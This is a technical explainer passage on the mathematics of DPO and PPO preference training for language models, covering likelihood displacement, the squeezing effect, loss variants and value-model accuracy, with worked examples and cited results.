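This cancellation requires both answers to be options in the same softmax, but each token of a real answer has its own softmax, which depends on the tokens before it. For example, suppose the preferred answer is "Take 5 mg twice a day", the rejected answer is "Take 50 mg twice a day", and "5" and "50" are single tokens. The two answers contribute identical gradients for "Take", which cancel. The context is still the same at the next position, so $\pi$ cancels and the step raises the logit of "5" and lowers that of "50", as in the table.

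After that, the contexts differ, so the pushes on the logits don't cancel even where the words are the same. For example, the step makes "mg" more likely after "Take 5" and less likely after "Take 50". Ren and Sutherland therefore write the DPO update as two separate terms, each with its own softmax and context. Each later token of the preferred answer gets a cross-entropy push scaled by the coefficient, and each later token of the rejected answer gets the opposite push. The network's shared parameters determine how far the two sets of pushes reinforce or undo each other.

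A gradient step on a single pair can still have a result similar to the four-answer calculation. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one such step. The preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. An answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely, while the likelihood of unrelated answers hardly changed. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many preferred answers became less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

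### What beta does

Beta appears twice in the coefficient, once in front of the sigmoid and once inside the margin. To separate the two effects, hold fixed the change in the log of the preferred-to-rejected ratio since the start of training, which is $m/\beta$:

| Change in log-ratio | Coefficient, $\beta = 0.01$ | Coefficient, $\beta = 0.1$ | Coefficient, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.0055 | 0.088 | 0.50 |
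| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| +20 | 0.0045 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

When the margin is negative, a larger beta increases both factors, and the policy gets a stronger push to catch up with the reference model. When the margin is positive, a larger beta increases the factor in front but shrinks the sigmoid. The coefficient still grows with beta until the margin reaches about 1.28. Ren and Sutherland describe the result as a smaller update, which is correct only above that point.

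The factor of beta in front of the gradient probably matters less in practice than it appears to in the formula. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which removes most of the effect of any constant multiplier. Beta then works mainly through the sigmoid, where it sets how much the model must widen the log-probability gap between the two answers, relative to the reference model, before the pair's gradient fades. They used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

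Beta also sets where training ends if raters disagree. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers C to S and the rest prefer S. The two kinds of label push in opposite directions, and the average coefficient comes to $\beta(\alpha - \sigma(m))$. Kim and colleagues prove a general version, in which an answer gains probability when it wins more comparisons than the model predicts. The push stops at $\sigma(m) = \alpha$. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the same end point as a ratio:

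$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

C starts out four times as likely as S. If 75% of raters prefer C, DPO moves the ratio to 12 to 1 with $\beta = 1$, and to about 236,000 to 1 with $\beta = 0.1$, the usual setting. Cross-entropy training on the same raters' preferred answers would settle at 3 to 1.

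If every label favours C, the update has no end point. This is true of most pairs in preference datasets, which record one rater's choice or only the majority's. The coefficient keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so how far the policy moves on such a pair depends partly on when developers stop training.

### How much weight should a badly ranked pair get?

Rafailov and colleagues justified the coefficient by noting that their baseline, which lacked it, produced gibberish. This is good evidence for shrinking the update once a pair is well separated, but much weaker evidence for enlarging it on pairs with negative margins, because a coefficient that stayed flat below zero and fell above it would also have stopped the update from pushing pairs apart indefinitely.

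The extra push doesn't seem to achieve much either. Chen and colleagues measured how often preference-tuned models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model trained with DPO, did so for 42% of pairs in one dataset, or 54% after a correction for length. Perfect optimisation would typically have reached 98% or more. They also found that DPO rarely corrects the order of a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly.

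Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, concluded that training should spend less effort on misranked pairs. They multiply the DPO loss by $p^\gamma$, where $p = \sigma(m)$ is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. This changes the weight $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m)\,p^\gamma(1 + \gamma\log p)$. They set $\gamma$ to 0.05 throughout, and also tested the opposite idea by multiplying the loss by $1-p$, which favours misranked pairs. Leaving out the common factor of beta, the weights are:

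| Margin | DPO | FocalPO | Opposite weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.708 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.423 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.028 |

FocalPO did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a fixed rival. It also beat SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, on every measure except Mistral's raw win rate:

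| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, DPO | 47.5 | 48.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, SimPO | 47.5 | 53.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, FocalPO | 49.8 | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, DPO | 18.6 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, SimPO | 21.4 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, FocalPO | 20.1 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

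The opposite weighting did worse than DPO, which Liu and colleagues take as support for their direction. But the comparison is uneven, because the opposite weighting departs much further from DPO than FocalPO does. DPO gives a pair at margin −2 about 7.4 times the weight of a pair at margin 2. FocalPO lowers that ratio to 6.0, while the opposite weighting raises it to 36.

FocalPO is also milder than its description suggests. Liu and colleagues describe a bell-shaped curve with its highest weights near a margin of zero, but with $\gamma = 0.05$ the formula peaks at about −2.2, so moderately misranked pairs still get the most weight. It would be a little surprising if such a small change explained all of the 6.5-point gain for Llama, most of which appears only after correcting for length.

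FocalPO's motivation also doesn't match its method. Chen and colleagues call a pair misranked when the rejected answer is more likely, whereas FocalPO uses the margin, which is zero for every pair at the start. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is 50 higher than for the preferred one, and training has closed 20 of that gap. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is now 2, so both DPO and FocalPO treat the pair as nearly finished, although the rejected answer's log-probability is still 30 higher. This may partly explain why DPO so rarely reverses a ranking, and FocalPO's reweighting doesn't address it.

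A better argument for caution is that a negative margin may mean the label is wrong. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a reasonably good policy will rank a mislabelled pair the opposite way to its label, which gives the pair a large coefficient. A real mistake by the model can produce the same margin, so they use a separate estimate of how uncertain the reward is to reduce the update. In tests on GPT-2 Medium, a small model, this improved on ordinary DPO.

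The model can also badly misrank an unimportant pair. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example, using a similar loss without a reference model. One pair has a reward gap of 10, and the model scores its two answers equally. The other has a gap of only 0.01, but the model scores the worse answer much higher. The second pair matters less but gets the larger weight, 0.92 against 0.50. Because the sigmoid cannot exceed 1, the difference is less than twofold.

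Other researchers want to train on more of the hard pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with small implicit reward gaps, on the grounds that they give stronger gradients and carry more information. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by the gap between the two answers' ratings instead. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs and found that results got worse as the gap narrowed. But using DPO on the clear pairs first, and then cross-entropy training on the preferred answers from the close pairs, gave better results than DPO alone.

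## Why DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities, so it can improve while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls by more. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured a severe case in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, where they trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 11.90 on average, which made a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 26.35 on average, so the gap grew by 14.45. With $\beta = 0.1$, that would reduce a typical pair's loss from 0.69 to about 0.21.

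Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called it a critical issue for DPO and related methods. How much it matters depends on where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. For example, moving probability from "Take 5 mg twice a day" to "Take 5 mg every twelve hours" is harmless, but moving it to "Take 50 mg twice a day" could harm someone.

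In the four-answer calculation, a DPO step on C and S always made C more likely. In a real network, a step can make the preferred answer less likely because the probabilities of different answers depend on shared parameters.

### Entangled gradients

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters by $k(g_w - g_l)$, where $k$ is the learning rate times the DPO coefficient. For a small step, the change in each log-probability is the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

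$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx k\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx k\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The inner product appears in both formulas, and Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement. The preferred answer becomes less likely whenever the inner product exceeds the squared norm of its own gradient. With $k = 1$, three cases look like this:

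| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | Inner product | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The middle row shows likelihood displacement, where both answers become less likely while the gap between them grows by 3. In the last row both answers become more likely, which is the wrong result if the aim was to make an unsafe answer rarer. The gap grows in every case because its change is $k\|g_w - g_l\|^2$.

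The probability of the answer with the longer gradient always moves in the intended direction, because the inner product of the two gradients can't exceed the product of their norms. Yuan and colleagues observe that the rejected answer often has the longer gradient. That would explain why both answers usually become less likely when displacement occurs.

For C and S in the dose example, the squared norms are 0.5 and 1.1 and the inner product is −0.2. C's log-probability therefore rises by $0.7k$, or 0.035 at the starting coefficient of 0.05, which matches the earlier step in its probability from 0.400 to 0.414. With free logits, the preferred answer's log-probability changes by $k(1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l))$, which is never negative. Razin and colleagues prove that the same expression holds for a real network, up to a positive factor, if both answers are single tokens and training changes only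 the final layer. Displacement can therefore occur only if the answers are longer or training also changes earlier layers.

When answers are longer, the words they share can make the preferred answer less likely. Suppose again that the preferred answer is "Take 5 mg twice a day" and the rejected one is "Take 50 mg twice a day", and that the model gives "mg" a probability of 0.95 after "5" and 0.90 after "50". Up to a common coefficient, DPO pushes the logit of "mg" up by 0.05 in the first context and down by 0.10 in the second. The network represents the two contexts almost identically, so each push largely carries over to the other context, and the logit of "mg" falls in both.

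Yuan and colleagues derive this effect for pairs of answers that differ in a single word. DPO leaves the probabilities of the words before the difference unchanged, raises the probability of the preferred word, and lowers the probabilities of the shared words after it. If the shared ending is long enough, the decreases outweigh the increase and the preferred answer becomes less likely. Their proof assumes that the shared words are more predictable after the preferred word than after the rejected one. That seems reasonable when the preferred word gives a normal dose and the rejected word an absurd one, but it won't hold for every pair.

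They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the answers were "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers ended in "sentiment", the preferred answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The token-level gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were strongly aligned.

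### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland start from the downward push alone. Suppose training lowers S in the dose example without raising anything. The logits of C, M, S and O move by (+0.4, +0.3, −0.9, +0.2), so the likeliest answer gets the largest boost. The table shows the result of one full step, first for the usual policy and then for one that is confident in the mildly wrong dose:

| Answer | Usual policy, before | After | Confident policy, before | After |
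|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (correct) | 0.400 | 0.464 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| M (mild error) | 0.300 | 0.315 | 0.900 | 0.955 |
| S (dangerous error) | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| O (no answer) | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.049 | 0.022 |

Under the confident policy, S had only 0.001 of probability to lose. M still gained 0.055, nearly all of it from C and O. The step was meant to suppress S, but it cut the probability of the correct dose by more than half. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

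For a small step, another answer $i$ gains probability only if

$$\pi(i) + \pi(y_l) > \sum_j \pi(j)^2.$$

In the usual policy, the right-hand side is 0.30. The left-hand side is well above this for C and M. For O it is exactly 0.30, so a tiny step would leave O's probability unchanged, and the full step lowers it slightly. In the confident policy, the right-hand side is 0.81, and only M exceeds it.

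The condition also implies that a smaller $\pi(y_l)$ makes it harder for any other answer to gain probability, so unlikely rejected answers are worse. Unlikely tokens also have larger gradients, and off-policy answers often contain them. DPO lowers the probability of these tokens however unlikely they already were.

Ren and Sutherland first checked this in a simple classifier with 50 classes. When they pushed down the most likely class, its probability went to the other likely classes, and the rest barely changed. When they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the most likely class gained probability and all the others lost it, including three that had been fairly likely.

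Ren and Sutherland then ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the same kinds of answers as in their cross-entropy experiments. In the main run, every kind became less likely, including rewordings of the preferred answers and unrelated sentences. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, or passes through the data, which was faster than the preferred answers themselves had risen under cross-entropy training. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one reason models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

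Running cross-entropy training for longer before DPO made the preferred answer's probability fall faster during DPO. The longer training had concentrated the policy on fewer answers and made the rejected ones less likely.

Their remedy sounds perverse. Before DPO, they ran cross-entropy training on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would start by pushing down something likely. They compared the result with the ordinary recipe, using Qwen1.5-1.8B and two AI judges:

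| DPO epochs | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it. This training may not prevent displacement, though. When Mouiche and Bahi tried it on Pythia-410M, the preferred answers fell by 12.2, about as much as without it, although unrelated answers fell less.

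The squeezing argument is also incomplete, as Ren and Sutherland acknowledge. When both answers share the same context, the upward push on the preferred answer cancels the squeeze, as it did in the DPO step on C and S. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar. How the two effects combine when the contexts are partly similar remains an open question.

### Where the probability goes

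Razin and colleagues found displacement where neither shared endings nor diverging contexts could explain it. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model would make a given statement, with one-word preferred and rejected answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. These figures are averages over ten runs and show the largest drop between any two points in training, rather than from start to end. The displacement was benign because the probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front.

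The result was worse when the preferred and rejected words meant nearly the same thing. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and after five steps the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40. By step 25, variants of "no" had gained the most instead, but a developer who stopped training early would have had a model that gave the opposite answer.

This happens because of how a network computes logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state, the network's summary of the text so far. A DPO step changes the earlier layers, which moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

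Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1.5, 0.5) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", so that the first coordinate roughly measures negation. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−0.5, −0.5). A step in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −1.0 and of "Yes" by +0.5. The step widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but it also moves away from negation. This can happen because subtracting two similar vectors removes most of what they have in common, and the difference can point in an unrelated or opposite direction.

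For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that estimates how much a pair will contribute to displacement. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states along the preferred and rejected answers, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the entanglement condition, but it uses hidden states instead of gradients, so it takes much less compute. To test it, DPO was run separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The order of the groups by score exactly matched their order by displacement. The likelihood of preferred answers fell most in the highest-scoring group and rose in the lowest-scoring one.

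The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, which is slightly at odds with the explanation based on shared words. Perhaps answers in ordinary preference datasets differ throughout, so word overlap matters mainly in near-identical pairs. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer did tend to be longer than the preferred one.

#### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

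The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and had each model write two answers per prompt. If only one answer was a refusal, they labeled it as preferred. If both refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose. They then ran DPO on these pairs.

After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO was mostly training the models to prefer one refusal to another, much as it had trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Llama initially refused twice to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after DPO.

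These pairs were on-policy, so the rejected answers were no less likely than the model's usual outputs. Sampling from the model may weaken the squeezing effect, but it doesn't prevent displacement, and it can increase displacement if the two samples are nearly the same. The learning rate may partly explain the size of the drop. Razin and colleagues used the largest rate at which training was stable, 50 times the one in their single-prompt runs.

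They compared two fixes. One added a cross-entropy term on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, and the other kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Both prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more. But the preferred answers moved in opposite directions. For Llama, their average log-probability changed as follows:

| Training | Change in preferred log-probability |
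|---|---|
| DPO | −48.1 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −27.7 |
| DPO with a cross-entropy term | +28.6 |

The model that refused most often had still become much less likely to produce the preferred refusals. Presumably the probability moved to other refusals. A falling preferred log-probability is therefore a warning sign but a poor measure of harm, and a method that only stops the fall may not address the harm itself.

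Filtering also discards most of the data. Keeping 5% of this training set leaves about 18 pairs, and refusal rates dropped again when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15%. Training on so few pairs gives the model less opportunity to drift, which may explain part of the smaller decline. Still, filtering mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. The remaining pairs usually contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer.

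### Reweighting the two pushes

Most other remedies change the loss. DPO gives the two gradients equal weight. Suppose a loss instead gives $g_w$ a weight of $a$ and $g_l$ a weight of $b$. With squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the preferred answer becomes more likely if $a/b$ is above 1.25, and the rejected one becomes less likely if $a/b$ is below 1.8. Yuan and colleagues propose setting this ratio to the rejected gradient's norm divided by the preferred gradient's, which here is 1.5. With $b = 1$, the changes are then +1 and −1.5, compared with −1 and −4 under equal weights. The proposed ratio is always within the range unless the two gradients are parallel.

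Adding a cross-entropy term raises $a$. Yuan and colleagues used several losses to train Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts. The four losses with a cross-entropy term all made the preferred summaries more likely, while DPO made both the preferred and the rejected summaries less likely. If the term is too strong, the rejected answer also becomes more likely, which happens in the example once $a/b$ passes 1.8.

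DPO-Shift lowers $b$ instead. It multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor below 1, which is the same for every pair at any given point in training. In the example, the factor would have to be between 0.56 and 0.8. At 0.9, the preferred answer would still become less likely.

Gate-DPO, the method that Mouiche and Bahi propose, lowers $b$ only for rejected answers that the policy already considers unlikely. It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate,

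$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. An answer with $s = 0.3$ gets almost the full push, one with $s = 0.1$ gets half, and one with $s = 0.05$ gets 8%. Training treats the gate as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by manipulating it. The gate also shrinks the margin that the loss sees once the rejected answer has fallen. That keeps the DPO coefficient higher for longer, so the preferred answer continues to receive an upward push. A second version replaces the average with the probability near the bottom of the answer's range, at the tenth percentile of its tokens.

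A different approach gives each answer its own target, so that the loss no longer depends only on the gap. Cal-DPO does this by adding a term that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed values. IPO still looks only at the gap, but aims for a finite one and stops there. Mouiche and Bahi ran all of these on Pythia-410M, and measured changes in log-probability from the start of preference training:

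| Method | Gap | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, average token | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, unlikely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

DPO-Shift barely helped, possibly because its factor was too close to 1 for this model. Gate-DPO did best, but Cal-DPO came close without a gate. All the methods that worked ended with a much smaller gap between the preferred and rejected answers than DPO, so some of their advantage may come from separating the answers less. Comparing the methods at equal gaps would show how much.

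The problem varies a good deal between models and datasets. Under ordinary DPO on the same dialogue data, preferred answers fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. For LLaMA-7B on the UltraFeedback dataset, they rose by 1.13. Gate-DPO raised them in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but it is less clear whether users would notice. AI judges preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%, but the lower win rates are weak evidence because only 30 prompts were used.

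### Changing the penalty behind the loss

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. The penalty is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, t\log t$ over all answers, where $t$ is an answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Each answer's term is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. This minimum does no harm when the penalty is summed over all answers, because any probability that one answer loses must go to others, whose terms then grow.

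The DPO loss contains only the answers in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss also follows from a penalty that covers only those answers. Under that penalty, the policy can lower the probability of both answers in a pair and move it to unseen answers without increasing the penalty. If at least one unseen answer has a reward as high as theirs, which is very likely among all possible answers, the best policy leaves both at 37% of their original probability or less.

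They therefore look for penalties whose lowest point is at $t = 1$ or above. Their method, SquaredPO, uses $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. This function is not convex, but they prove that the DPO derivation works without convexity. The implicit reward changes from $\beta\log t$ to $\beta(\log t)/t$, so a preferred answer that falls to 1% of its original probability loses a hundred times as much implicit reward as in DPO.

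The formula also limits how far the rejected answer falls. Suppose the rejected answer has become 200 times less likely, the preferred one hasn't moved and $\beta$ is 0.01. The margin is then 10.6 under SquaredPO, so the gradient has mostly vanished. Under DPO the margin is only 0.05, so the gradient is still almost at full strength. SquaredPO also stops raising a preferred answer once it is about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and lowers it if it goes higher. Together, these effects keep the policy much closer to its starting point.

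Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries for four epochs, using DPO and SquaredPO. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely again in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred summaries still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by a smaller amount. This is consistent with the theory, which proves only that the condition on the penalty is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

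GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of the untrained model:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one epoch DPO was, if anything, slightly ahead, and the two methods scored almost the same on general benchmarks. After four epochs DPO had badly damaged the model. SquaredPO avoided this damage, but at 51% it had hardly improved on the untrained model. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, so it may do better with tuning. On these numbers, stopping DPO after one epoch would have worked just as well as SquaredPO.

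## PPO: advantages, the value baseline and ratio clipping

Unlike DPO, PPO trains on the policy's own samples, so an answer that becomes likely by accident soon appears among them and gets scored. Its advantage, which is the reward it received minus the reward a value baseline predicted, determines whether the update raises or lowers its probability and how strongly. Ratio clipping removes the incentive to change the probabilities of the same samples too much.

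### The policy gradient and its baseline

For one prompt, the expected reward is $J = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y)$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big].$$

Estimating the average on the right requires only sampled answers and their rewards, with each answer's reward as its gradient coefficient. Subtracting a number $b$ from every reward changes every coefficient by the same amount. If $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled answer, the expected update stays the same, because equal changes to the coefficients cancel on average when the answers are sampled from the policy itself. PPO can't use a constant coefficient for the same reason. The choice of $b$ does affect how much individual updates vary around the expected update.

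In the dose example, suppose the correct dose C earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. The policy's expected reward is then 0.4, which serves as the baseline. A sampled C has an advantage of +0.6, and any other answer, including M or S, has an advantage of −0.4. The KL penalty is at its minimum at the start, so it doesn't affect the first step.

| Sampled answer | How often | Advantage | Push on C | Push on M | Push on S | Push on O |
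|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (correct) | 40% | +0.6 | +0.36 | −0.18 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| M (mild error) | 30% | −0.4 | +0.16 | −0.28 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| S (dangerous error) | 10% | −0.4 | +0.16 | +0.12 | −0.36 | +0.08 |
| O (no answer) | 20% | −0.4 | +0.16 | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.32 |
| Average | | | +0.24 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

This average is again the exact-match policy gradient, which is 0.4 times the cross-entropy push towards C. One average step with a learning rate of 1 raises C from 0.400 to 0.482 and lowers S from 0.100 to 0.091. M shrinks faster than S, as it did under cross-entropy training, so the share of wrong-dose answers that are dangerous rises from 25% to 27%.

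The variance of a single update, meaning its average squared distance from this expectation, is 0.12 without the baseline and 0.072 with it. The difference can be far larger, because training on comparisons determines a reward model's scores only up to an added constant. If every reward were 10 points higher, the variance would be about 74 without a baseline and still 0.072 with a baseline of 10.4.

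The expected reward is close to the best baseline here, which is 0.29 and would give 0.063. A baseline above 0.57 makes the updates noisier than using no baseline.

### Advantages for single tokens

So far, every token in an answer has shared one advantage. PPO can improve on this with a value model, often called a critic, which predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens already written. Suppose the policy writes a wrong dose in three tokens. Its chance of ending with a correct answer is 0.4 both before and after the first token. The second token is the wrong number, which lowers the chance to 0.1 because the policy might still correct itself. It doesn't, and the final reward is 0.

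The differences are 0, −0.3 and −0.1, so the second token accounts for most of the decrease. *OPPO* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to tokens, treats this one-step difference as the ideal token-level advantage. The differences sum to the advantage of the whole answer, which is the final reward minus the starting value, or −0.4.

PPO usually blends one-step differences with the final outcome through generalised advantage estimation. With $\delta_t$ for the one-step difference at token $t$, the estimate is

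$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

| Token | Value before | Value after | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.175 | −0.4 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.35 | −0.4 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 (final reward) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the sum reduces to the final reward minus the value before the token. The harmless first token then gets the same negative advantage as the wrong number. Over many samples, the first token's advantage averages to zero, because 40% of the answers with the same opening end correctly and give it +0.6. At $\lambda = 0$ a single sample is enough to assign the negative advantage to the wrong number alone, provided the value model's prediction drops right after it. If the model still predicted 0.4 after the wrong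 number, the differences would be 0, 0 and −0.4, and the third token would get all of the negative advantage.

### How accurate value models are

Ordinary value models seem to be bad at finding such drops. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested one during maths training of Qwen3-8B-Base. At nine points in each response, they had the policy write 128 continuations and counted how many ended correctly. The value model predicted the direction of change between neighbouring points correctly 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance. In one response, the policy went from a correct step to a false claim that an equation had only one solution. The policy's chance of success fell by 0.992, but the value model's prediction rose by 0.036.

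Their remedy changes how the value model builds its prediction. If the reward is 0 or 1, the value is a probability of success, and by Bayes' rule each new token adds

$$\log\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{token}\mid\text{failure})}$$

to its log-odds. A drop from 0.4 to 0.1 means the token is six times as common in failed answers as in successful ones. The TPPO value model therefore outputs one number per token, adds them up and passes the total through a sigmoid. Average accuracy on seven maths tests rose from 34.6 with ordinary PPO to 41.6 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5 to 45.9 for the 8-billion one. GRPO, which has no value model, scored 35.4 and 38.5, so the ordinary value model had brought no benefit.

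It is less clear that better tracking explains the gain. With the policy held fixed, the new design raised directional accuracy only from 50.70% to 52.71%. The accuracy of the advantages' signs improved much more, by 15 to 20 percentage points over most of training. But at $\lambda = 1$, with rewards of 0 or 1, the sign depends only on the reward as long as predicted values stay between 0 and 1. The sigmoid keeps them in that range, while an ordinary value model can predict 1.2 and make a correct answer's advantage negative. So the sigmoid probably accounts for most of the improvement in signs. Wang and colleagues found that adding a sigmoid and a matching loss to ordinary PPO improved it, though by less than the full method did.

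In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) also found that value predictions outside the reward range cause problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. PPO's reward rose and then collapsed. Limiting each token's absolute change in probability, instead of its probability ratio, made training stable at $\lambda = 1$ but not at 0.99, where errors in the value model bias the advantages. Forcing predicted values into the reward range helped, as did training the value model on the observed final reward instead of a target that contained its own earlier predictions. The value model had fitted that earlier target almost perfectly, but the policy's training had remained unstable.

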